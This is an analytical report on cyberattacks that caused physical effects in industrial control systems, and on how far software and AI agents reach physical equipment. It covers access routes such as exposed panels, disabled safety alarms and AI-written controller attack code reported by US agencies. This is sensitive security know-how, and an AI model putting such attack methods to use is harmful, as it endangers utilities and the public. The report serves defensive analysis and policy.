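People have attacked physical equipment through software for more than 25 years, spilling sewage, cutting off power and heating, and breaking machines. Nobody is known to have caused a blackout through solar inverters, and no attack on industrial controls is publicly known to have killed anyone.

The table lists the best-documented attacks with a physical effect. It also includes the attack on Polish energy sites, which damaged control equipment but didn't interrupt supply. The last column shows how the attackers got access and what else they needed.

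| Date | Target | Physical effect | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2000 | Sewage system in Maroochy, Australia | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled | Repeated over about two months | Former contractor, within radio range |
| January 2008 | Trams in Łódź, Poland | Four trams derailed and about a dozen people were hurt | Brief | Teenager near the tracks, after long study |
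| 2009–2010 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 centrifuges broke | Months | Carried media, years of study and reportedly an insider |
| Reported in 2014 | German steelworks | Serious damage to the plant | Not published | Remote, with detailed knowledge of industrial controls |
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours | Remote, after at least six months inside |
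| December 2016 | Substation near Kyiv, Ukraine | Part of the city lost power | About an hour | Remote, after long preparation |
| June and August 2017 | Saudi petrochemical plant | Two emergency shutdowns | Not officially published | Remote, after about three years inside |
| October 2022 | Ukrainian electricity company | A power cut during missile strikes | Not published | Remote, after months inside |
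| December 2023 | Small water scheme in Ireland | About 180 homes lost water | Two days | Remote only |
| January 2024 | Water tank in Muleshoe, Texas | The tank overflowed | Under an hour | Remote only |
| January 2024 | District heating in Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat | Almost two days | Remote, after nine months inside |
| April 2025 | Dam in Bremanger, Norway | A valve opened fully | Four hours | Remote only |
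| December 2025 | Polish energy sites | Control equipment broke, but power and heat continued | Supply not interrupted | Remote, with months inside the main heat plant |
| July 2026 | US water systems | Pressure loss and flooding | Varied | Remote only |

"Remote only" means there is no public evidence that the attack involved an insider, storage media carried into the site, or long study of the site. Investigators could still find such evidence.

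### A contractor's revenge and a secret weapon

Vitek Boden had worked for the company that installed radio controls at Maroochy's sewage pumping stations. He left in December 1999 and applied for a job with the local council, which turned him down. Over the next few months he sent the stations false commands at least 46 times, using a laptop and a radio. Pumps stopped when they should have run, and alarms didn't reach the central computer. Sewage poured into parks, a creek and the grounds of a hotel, and killed marine life.

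Boden's knowledge of the system mattered as much as his radio. Engineers spent weeks looking for faults in the new installation, partly because his false commands looked like ordinary ones. Police caught him in April 2000 with the equipment in his car, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing staff normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

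The plant's controls had no internet connection, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence took an early version inside. According to the New York Times, the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet and tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Neither government has officially admitted this.

Even this effort delayed Iran by only about two years at the highest estimate, and by almost nothing at the lowest. Iran kept producing enriched uranium throughout. The broken centrifuges were a permanent loss, but Iran had spares and could build more.

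### Two winters on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies. Operators at one company watched the cursor move on their screens as it happened. The intruders had been in the companies' networks for at least six months, which gave them time to learn how each company ran its grid.

Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, so all customers had power again within about six hours. But the intruders had also ruined some of the devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, and staff were still operating some breakers by hand months later.

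A year later, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv through a single large substation. The loss was about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's night-time demand, and staff again restored power manually, this time in about an hour. The attackers also tried to disable the substation's protective relays, but failed because of mistakes in their software. If they had succeeded, staff could have damaged the grid by switching the power back on.

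### The safety system in Saudi Arabia

In 2017 intruders reached the independent safety controllers at a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Investigators named the malware Triton, after the controllers' brand, Triconex.

The plant shut down unexpectedly in June, and staff attributed it to a mechanical fault. It shut down again in August, and investigators found the intruders' software. The intruders had made a mistake that the controllers detected as an internal fault, so the controllers stopped the process, as designed. A safe shutdown is the only known physical effect of an attack on a safety system.

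The attack could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas, because an intruder who controls the safety system can prevent the plant from shutting down in an emergency. Nobody has shown what the intruders meant to do next. They had first entered the company's network about three years earlier. Someone had left the controllers' physical keys in the position that allows new programs to be loaded, so turning the keys by hand could have blocked this attack.

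*Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting* (Slowik, 2026) lists the 2016 Kyiv attack and the Saudi plant attack as the only publicly known attacks on industrial protection or safety systems before 2026. Both appear to have failed in their main aim.

### Lviv, Bremanger and Poland

In January 2024, attackers changed the readings of heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine. The system then pumped cold water to more than 600 apartment buildings in freezing weather. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found that the attackers had first entered the heating company's network in April 2023. Engineers took almost two days to restore the heat.

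The Norwegian dam was a much simpler target. On April 7, 2025, someone used a control panel that was open to the internet, reportedly with a weak password, and opened a valve fully. An extra 497 litres a second flowed out for four hours, until staff noticed. That comes to

497 × 60 × 60 × 4 ≈ 7.2 million litres

The water released was about nine times the volume of the Maroochy spill, but it did no damage because it was clean and the riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres a second. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

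Hackers attacked Poland on December 29, 2025, during severe winter weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, lists the targets as numerous wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The hackers damaged equipment that connected the farms to the grid operators, and Dragos said some of it was beyond repair. Paganini (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* that the operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity and heat kept flowing. At the heat plant, security software blocked an attempt to erase computers.

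CERT Polska blamed the attack on a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, but the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The intruders also attacked a smaller heat plant that day. It heats the homes of 50,000 people, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. CERT Polska took more than three months to analyse the attack and published the report in August 2026. The intruders' way in involved a private mobile network, a route CERT Polska had not seen in any earlier attack. US agencies had recommended such networks only days before as one way to isolate industrial equipment from the internet, but an isolated network still needs protection against people who get into it.

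### Oldsmar and Colonial Pipeline

Two of the most famous cases, both from 2021, aren't in the table.

A 2021 incident at the water works in Oldsmar, Florida, is weak evidence about cyberattacks because it may not have been one. In February of that year, officials announced that an intruder had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) to about 100 times its normal level. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once, before it had an effect. Two years later, a former city manager said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it couldn't confirm that anyone had broken in.

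In May 2021, criminals locked files on Colonial Pipeline's office computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack might spread to the controls. The pipeline was down for about five days, and some petrol stations in the south-eastern United States ran dry. Nobody is known to have sent a false command to a pump or valve. Colonial belongs with the outages that happen because an owner no longer trusts its software.

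### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, saw attacks on more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. One utility can own several exposed systems, so fewer than 100 utilities may have been attacked, although most reports treat the figure as 100 utilities. Even 100 utilities would be about 0.07% of the country's public water systems, which number about 152,000 according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

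The targets included more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. The intruders locked staff out of controllers. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports loss of pressure and flooding. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities may tell people to boil their water. CISA (2026) confirms that some utilities did so and that some plants had to rely on "sustained manual operations".

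SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) describes the attacks more mildly, as largely attempts to gain access, and cites CISA as saying that none caused significant disruption. CISA's statement may be fair for the country as a whole, but SecureWorld's description doesn't fit the attacks that caused flooding. Officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

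Investigators hadn't publicly said who was responsible, though TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* mentions reports that point to an Iranian group.

*What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure* (Lake, 2026) reports that waves of attacks also hit refrigeration across Europe in 2026. Cold storage is a vulnerable target because the goods can be worth far more than the machine, and staff can't sell meat that has been warm overnight even if restarting the compressor takes only minutes.

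#### From screens to safety controls

Another campaign has had less visible effects but worries specialists more. In late 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, broke into at least 75 devices in the United States and left political messages on operator screens. On November 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the group had moved on to manipulating safety controls. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) lists water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain among the group's targets.

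At one US site, intruders left the ordinary control program working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits, according to the FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), updated on July 22. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone knowing. Unit 42's finding on safety controls isn't fully independent evidence, because it cites CISA's reporting, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026).

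Slowik knew of no physically destructive attack in the campaign by late July, and Wes (2026), in *[SIGNALS WEEKLY] CyberAv3ngers*, notes that Unit 42's report doesn't establish physical damage either. But a disabled alarm may have no effect until something else goes wrong, perhaps months later.

### Remote access is enough for local disruption

The cases in Ireland, Texas and Norway, and the 2026 case in the United States, suggest that a stranger with an internet connection can disrupt a physical service. None of the four is known to have required a visit to the site or an accomplice. In Muleshoe, Texas, intruders used an exposed remote login to override the pump controls, according to KELA, a security company.

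Access to a device doesn't guarantee a physical effect. CyberAv3ngers broke into 75 devices in 2023, and most of the break-ins caused no known loss of service. At the best-known site, in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff switched a pressure station to manual control and the water kept flowing. The FBI and EPA found that the effects in July 2026 depended partly on what the controller did. An intruder who takes over a controller that only monitors a tank can cut off the operators' readings but can't empty the tank.

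The known effects of attacks made without long preparation have also been local. The attackers who cut power to 225,000 customers and those who cut heat to 600 buildings had each spent months inside the victims' networks. The 2026 water campaign is a partial exception because it hit many places within days. According to the FBI and EPA, contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an intruder could reuse what had worked at one utility. The campaign still caused many small disruptions rather than one large one, but the difference would matter less if there were enough of them.

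### Lasting damage has usually taken knowledge or time

Breaking a machine is harder than stopping it. Engineers design equipment to survive ordinary mistakes, so an attacker has to find a harmful condition that the controls, safety system and staff won't correct in time. That condition depends on the plant.

The clearest cases fit this pattern. Stuxnet's makers studied the centrifuges for years, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said the steelworks' attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls. But preparation doesn't guarantee success. The intruders at the Saudi plant had three years and still shut it down by accident. Boden used his inside knowledge to spill sewage rather than to break machines.

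In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that connected it to the grid. The test showed that commands alone can destroy a heavy machine, although the researchers knew exactly what they were testing. The Łódź tram derailments suggest that individuals, not only governments, can do serious harm. A 14-year-old boy caused them with a modified television remote control, although he had studied the tram system for a long time and had to be near the tracks.

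The attack in Poland shows that the definition of lasting damage also matters. The intruders ruined control devices at many sites in a single day without harming a turbine. Control devices cost far less than turbines and are easier to replace, but someone has to travel to every site to replace them.

The safety changes of 2026 could become the most important counterexample to the view that serious damage requires long study of the target, because the intruders reached those controllers over the internet. According to IntelFusions, they had spent 18 months building a network of rented servers, but that is different from studying one plant for years. If such changes ever cause an explosion, that view will look much weaker.

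### What manual operation can and can't do

Staff restored power by hand after both Ukrainian blackouts. In 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that earlier Iranian-linked attacks had forced some water systems to operate manually for a time. Colonial ran one of its smaller lines by hand for part of its shutdown. Local staff also helped in July 2026 by quickly isolating the affected systems, according to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

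Manual operation works best when the process is slow and there are enough people. Suppose a utility loses remote control of 30 pumping stations and has five operators. If each visit takes 40 minutes, including the drive, one round takes

30 × 40 / 5 = 240 minutes, or four hours

A network can cope with that if it has eight hours of stored water, but not if it has only two. With 300 stations, a round would take the same staff 40 hours. An attack on many sites at once is therefore worse than the sum of small attacks, because the same few people must handle all of them.

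Having staff on the ground did not prevent outages of about two days in Lviv and at the Irish water scheme. In Lviv, the outage left people without heat in January. Manual operation also came too late to help in Maroochy, where the sewage had already reached the creek, and it couldn't have repaired the centrifuges at Natanz.

Controls can still be unsafe after service is restored. A controller may retain the intruder's changes even after staff disconnect it from the internet, and the backup may contain them too. The FBI and EPA therefore tell utilities to check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. Until engineers finish these checks, staff may have to keep running the plant by hand, which takes them away from their usual work.

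This protection could weaken as utilities automate. In 2015, Ukraine's power companies had staff who were used to switching breakers by hand. A utility that hasn't done this for years may lack the staff and practice to do it.

### Attacks that nobody reports

The public record is incomplete, and it is more likely to omit some kinds of attack than others. A blackout in a city is hard to hide, but a company can replace a broken machine without telling anyone. Germany's government never named the steelworks. The Maroochy engineers and the staff of the Saudi plant first looked for ordinary faults, and staff elsewhere may never have looked further. The record is therefore stronger evidence that cyberattacks rarely cause large blackouts than that they rarely damage equipment.

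Intruders can also keep access for use in a war, which a list of past physical effects leaves out. According to the security company CloudSEK, Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years before US agencies described them in 2024. They had caused no known physical effect.

Reports can also overstate attacks. Hackers exaggerate for publicity, and officials may announce an attack before ruling out a mistake, as perhaps happened in Oldsmar. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published a video that seemed to show molten steel spilling at an Iranian steelworks, and said it had caused the spill. The company's chief executive said the attack had failed. Both sides had reasons to mislead, so the case is too uncertain to include in the table.

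### Does AI lower the expertise needed?

Attackers are now using AI against industrial equipment, but the public evidence covers preparation rather than physical effects. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and other agencies, says intruders used AI to write attack programs for a common family of controllers. It says this is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". The agencies think the intruders were exploring targets and preparing to cause disruption later. The advisory lists possible physical consequences but doesn't report that any had happened.

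The agencies have seen evidence that the public hasn't, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they don't compare attackers with and without AI, or say how skilled these attackers already were. The researcher who found the flaw in APsystems' inverters estimated how much time AI saved in finding a way in, but not in causing a power cut.

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments and several infrastructure sectors since at least October. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes tools that automate most of a break-in, from looking for weaknesses to copying data. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Skinner adds that CISA has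 responded to "numerous" attacks involving such tools.

The attacks in the FBI's warning target data and accounts, and the FBI describes no physical effects. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gave no count of incidents. The warning is good evidence that AI makes break-ins faster, but it provides little evidence about whether a beginner could now damage a plant.

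The simplest attacks didn't require AI. Someone opened a valve in Norway through a poorly protected panel, and no agency has said that AI caused the flooding in July 2026. AI could mainly make attacks like these more frequent, by finding exposed equipment faster and trying many sites at once. The limits on manual recovery would then matter more, because a utility's operators can visit only so many pumps in a day.

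The larger change would come if AI could replace the years of study behind an attack like Stuxnet. The Iranian-linked intruders copied control programs from the plants they entered, and a capable model could probably help explain what such a program does. The model would still have to work out how the real equipment behaves and account for safety devices and operators' manual habits that the program doesn't describe. There is no public case of an attacker using AI to do this and then causing lasting damage.

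## Whether the reachable share will grow or shrink

The attacks of 2026 gave owners a reason to disconnect equipment, but falling costs give them reasons to connect more of it. A water utility might do both in the same year, putting its old controllers behind a login and buying its first connected pumps.

### Agents that use ordinary screens

Many business programs have no API, or one that covers only part of what users can do on screen. Companies have long used automation software to click through such programs, but it followed fixed instructions and could fail when a developer moved a button. An AI agent instead takes a screenshot, chooses an action, clicks or types, and repeats with a new screenshot that shows the result.

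One example is the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) describes how it shops. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then requests pages from Amazon just as it would for a person, so Amazon doesn't have to build anything for this to work.

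These agents have improved quickly. In October 2024 an early agent from Anthropic completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop work, compared with about 72% for people. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test.

Agents have made it practical to automate work through many existing screen interfaces that were previously too expensive to automate. A water utility, for example, could now let an agent use a twenty-year-old inventory system without replacing it, though the agent would still need an account.

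### Common connectors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easier to link systems that have an API. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. Someone writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists each available tool with its description and required inputs. An agent reads the list and sends back, for example, the name of the order-lookup tool and an order number. The server passes the request to the company's system and returns the answer.

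A shared standard such as MCP removes the need to build a separate link for every pair of programs. Connecting 10 agent products to 200 business programs one pair at a time would take 2,000 links. With a shared standard, each product and program needs only one connector, or 210 in all. Few companies need every pair, so the actual reduction is smaller. MCP doesn't give anyone new permission to use a system.

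### Replacing old equipment

Connected equipment spreads slowly because old machines last a long time. Suppose 20% of a region's pumps are connected, pumps last 25 years, and every new one is connected. If the pumps' ages are evenly spread and the connected ones are the newest, owners will replace the oldest 40% over the next ten years, all of them unconnected. The connected share will then be only 60%, even though nobody has bought an unconnected pump for fifteen years.

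Equipment can also lose its connection while it is still in use. When US mobile carriers shut down their 3G networks in 2022, many older cars lost their remote functions. The oldest Nest thermostats later lost theirs too.

### Robots

Robots let software do work that people did by hand. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, but the total grew by only about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots made up for old ones that went out of use.

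China installed 354,000 of the new robots, almost 60,000 more than in 2024. Worldwide installations rose by about the same number, so the rest of the world combined installed about as many as in 2024. Installations rose in the United States and India but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

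There are now 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). South Korea has one for every nine. Most work is outside factories, though. If each of the world's 5 million industrial robots did the work of five people, which is only an assumption, together they would do less than 1% as much work as the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers.

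Robots for other kinds of work are also selling well. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints the federation's announcement. Nearly half of them move goods.

Humanoid robots are still rare for the amount of attention they get. Buyers took about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, roughly 1% of the number of industrial robots installed. Most current uses are specialised, and many need a person to steer the robot remotely. The federation says humanoids are held back by high training and maintenance costs, unfinished safety standards and the lack of a strong business case. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that the robot maker Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock-market listing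 and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid companies.

Even if humanoid sales doubled every year from 2025, they would not pass industrial-robot installations until 2033, assuming installations kept growing by 7% a year.

Robots mostly extend the reach of their owners' software. A factory robot is normally on a private network, and an outside customer's program can at most order the part the robot makes. Many robots also repeat a single job, so making a different part may require an engineer to fit a new gripper and reprogram the robot.

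### Taking equipment offline and keeping foreign makers out

The clearest move away from the public internet so far is in industrial control, where the number of exposed Rockwell controllers has fallen by nearly half since 2020. A controller taken off the public internet usually moves to a narrower access class, because staff can still operate it through a private network. It becomes unreachable by software only if the owner removes the modem and sends someone to the site instead.

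Governments have also restricted who can make connected equipment. A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans passenger cars with Chinese or Russian software for connectivity or automated driving, starting with the 2027 model year, and extends the ban to connectivity hardware for the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. American buyers will still get cars that accept remote commands from other companies' servers.

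Lithuania went further with energy equipment. A 2024 law bars companies from countries Lithuania considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts. Existing sites had until May 2026 to comply. Owners can keep a Chinese inverter and run it through a system its maker can't access, so this law too narrows remote access without ending it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in energy and other critical sectors.

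These rules protect a grid from one foreign company switching off many inverters at once. They help less if the replacement equipment also depends on a single maker's servers, which an intruder could break into.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act makes it more expensive to sell a connected product in the EU. Its main rules, which apply from December 11, 2027, require manufacturers to make products secure by default, with no known exploitable flaws, and to supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

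The European Commission estimated in 2022 that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. The burden will differ a lot between products because much of the cost doesn't depend on how many a company sells. If security updates for a product cost €100,000 a year for five years, they add 50 cents to the cost of each inverter for a company that sells a million, but €50 to each kettle for a company that sells 10,000.

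The act will therefore probably lead manufacturers to remove the connection from some cheap household products, where it was never very useful. For most industrial equipment, they are more likely to keep the connection but eliminate default passwords and close open ports, which moves the device to a narrower access class. Cautious owners could even connect more equipment if products become safer.

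### Amazon against shopping agents

Websites can't easily stop people from visiting with an agent, though Amazon has tried several ways. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon (2025) objected that this could make returns difficult, and says Perplexity agreed to stop. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, which used customers' own accounts. Comet didn't send Amazon a label showing that an agent was active. Such a label would have let Amazon block the agent.

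Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian hacking laws, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping agent out of Amazon accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that the order had kept the agent out. But Smith shows that the courts suspended the order from the start, so it probably never took effect.

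On August 4 the appeals court threw out the order. Hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court found that the shopper was accessing Amazon and using the agent as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. On September 10 the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

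The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the case continues. It also relies on Comet running on the shopper's own machine, so it does not establish a general right to shop by agent. A court might well decide differently if an agent used a browser in its developer's data centre, because the developer's computers would then contact Amazon directly.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 20 it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Shoppers saw a message that said an unauthorised agent's access violated the conditions they had accepted, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

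Websites often use a file called robots.txt to ask particular bots to stay away. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that this wouldn't have worked against Muse, because Muse has no name of its own that Amazon could list. Bots also comply with the file voluntarily.

Amazon says Meta's Muse assistant doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Both companies also have a commercial interest. Bishop (2026) points out in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that the wider fight is about who controls the relationship with the customer. An agent that goes straight to one product may skip the advertisements Amazon sells, and Amazon has shopping agents of its own.

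Amazon is keeping its shop online, and the trade publication Customer Experience Dive noted when the company sued that it wants to work with outside agents on its own terms. If it succeeds, only agents Amazon approves will be allowed in customers' accounts, which is a narrower access class. Perplexity argues that customers should be able to choose their own assistant, as they can choose a human one. That is a fair argument about choice, but it doesn't address Amazon's complaint that it can't tell when an agent is in an account.

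### Cash and manual controls

Some laws protect cash as an alternative to electronic payment. New York City has required most shops to accept cash since 2020, and Norway strengthened a similar right for customers in staffed shops in October 2024. Since September 2024, large banks in Britain have had to check whether local people can get cash, and to fill any serious gaps. These laws don't stop shops from taking cards, so they affect how much people use electronic payments more than they affect how many payments software could make.

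Rules on manual operation work in a similar way. China will require new car models to have door handles with a mechanical release from January 2027, so people can get out if the electronics fail. An app can still unlock the doors. Wisconsin also requires a manual override at some unattended water plants. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, US regulators required pipeline operators to separate their networks so the controls could keep running safely if intruders got into the office computers.

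Such rules limit the harm when software fails or sends a bad command. They may even increase how much software can reach, since regulators are more likely to allow remote operation when people can take over.

### More reach, but less of it open

Total reach can grow while fewer systems are open to strangers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machines, owners connect 250 more over ten years, all behind logins or on private networks. They also disconnect 50 and move 25 from the open internet to a service that requires an account.

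| Who can reach the machine | Today | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 50 | 20 |
| Account holders | 150 | 330 |
| Only users inside a private network | 200 | 250 |
| Nobody, through software | 600 | 400 |
| **Total that software can reach** | **400** | **600** |

The reachable share rises from 40% to 60%, while the openly reachable share falls from 5% to 2%. The 25 machines that moved behind a login don't affect the total at all. It changes only when owners connect or disconnect a machine:

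change in total reach = 250 − 50 = 200

A count of exposed devices would show a 60% fall over the same ten years. Someone who saw only that count might conclude that software could control fewer of these machines.

Narrower access classes also concentrate control. In the example, the number of machines that depend on companies that manage accounts rises from 150 to 330. If one company serves most of them, someone who steals a single staff account there could reach more machines than a stranger can today.

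### The case for continued growth

Operators who disconnect equipment have to pay people to do what the connection did. For the utility with 30 pumping stations that each need a 40-minute visit, one round takes 20 hours of work, so a daily round takes 7,300 hours a year, or nearly four full-time workers. Moving the stations to a private network would also remove them from the open internet, and would usually cost much less.

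Labour shortages also tend to increase the reachable share. The International Federation of Robotics expects ageing populations and new factories in high-wage countries to increase demand for robots, while better AI and easier programming reduce the cost of installing them. Its members make and sell robots, so it has an interest in optimistic forecasts. Factories also buy robots when they expect orders, which labour shortages don't create, so shortages alone may not increase demand. Japan's robot installations fell sharply in 2025 despite a severe shortage of workers.

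Renting makes robots easier to try, since a warehouse can rent ten for the Christmas season instead of buying them. In the United States, renting is already the main way companies get professional service robots for transport and logistics, according to LiveNews.co.nz.

Competition matters most in commerce. If customers like using agents, a shop that refuses agents may lose sales to one that accepts them. Amazon can refuse them with less risk because so many people start their shopping there, but a small shop has less bargaining power. This pressure is still weak because few people seem to buy through agents.

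### The case for a turn

The strongest reason to expect some equipment to be disconnected entirely is that narrower access may not be safe enough. Intruders got into one of the Polish heat plants attacked in December 2025 even though it was on a private mobile network. If attackers keep stealing accounts and breaking into vendors' servers, owners of dangerous equipment may decide that no remote command is worth the risk. US nuclear plants already block remote commands by using links that only send data out. Regulators could require the same of large chemical plants or water works, especially after an attack that killed people.

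Liability could have a similar effect. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to apply a new product liability law that treats software as a product. Under it, manufacturers can be liable when a defect, including one caused by missing security updates, injures someone or damages property. A pump controller manufacturer might then offer remote readings but not remote commands, which would remove the actuate grade while keeping the read grade.

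Geopolitics is a weaker reason to expect the reachable share to shrink. The American and Lithuanian rules mostly change who can control the equipment, and countries that ban foreign equipment usually want a connected version of their own. A ban does reduce reach when no affordable substitute exists and owners keep their old equipment longer.

Over the next decade, the total share that software can reach seems more likely to grow than shrink. Connections save owners labour every day, and owners can respond to most attacks cheaply by narrowing access without disconnecting their systems. The openly reachable part could easily shrink as a result. A serious attack through a private network would be the best reason to revise this forecast.

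### What to measure

No published figure tracks total reach, but several measurements together would show which way it is moving.

| Measurement | If reach is growing | If reach is shrinking | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of controllers that accept commands from outside the site | Rises | Falls | No |
| Share of new products with a connection, before and after December 2027 | Stays level or rises | Falls, even for expensive equipment | For a few products, such as cars |
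| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Rises in most countries | Falls, or rises only in China | Yes, yearly |
| Share of humanoid robots that work without remote steering | Rises | Stays low | No |
| Share of shopping agents' visits that sites refuse | Falls | Rises | No, though Cloudflare publishes errors for crawlers |

The first measurement is the most useful, and regulators could collect it by asking utilities and factories the same questions every year. They should ask separately about readings and commands, because a plant that installs a one-way link still sends out all its data but no longer accepts outside commands. Comparing the answers with counts of exposed devices from a single scanner would show how much of any fall in exposure came from disconnection. If exposure halved while the share of controllers that accept outside commands stayed the same, owners would have moved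 their equipment behind logins and private networks without giving up remote control.
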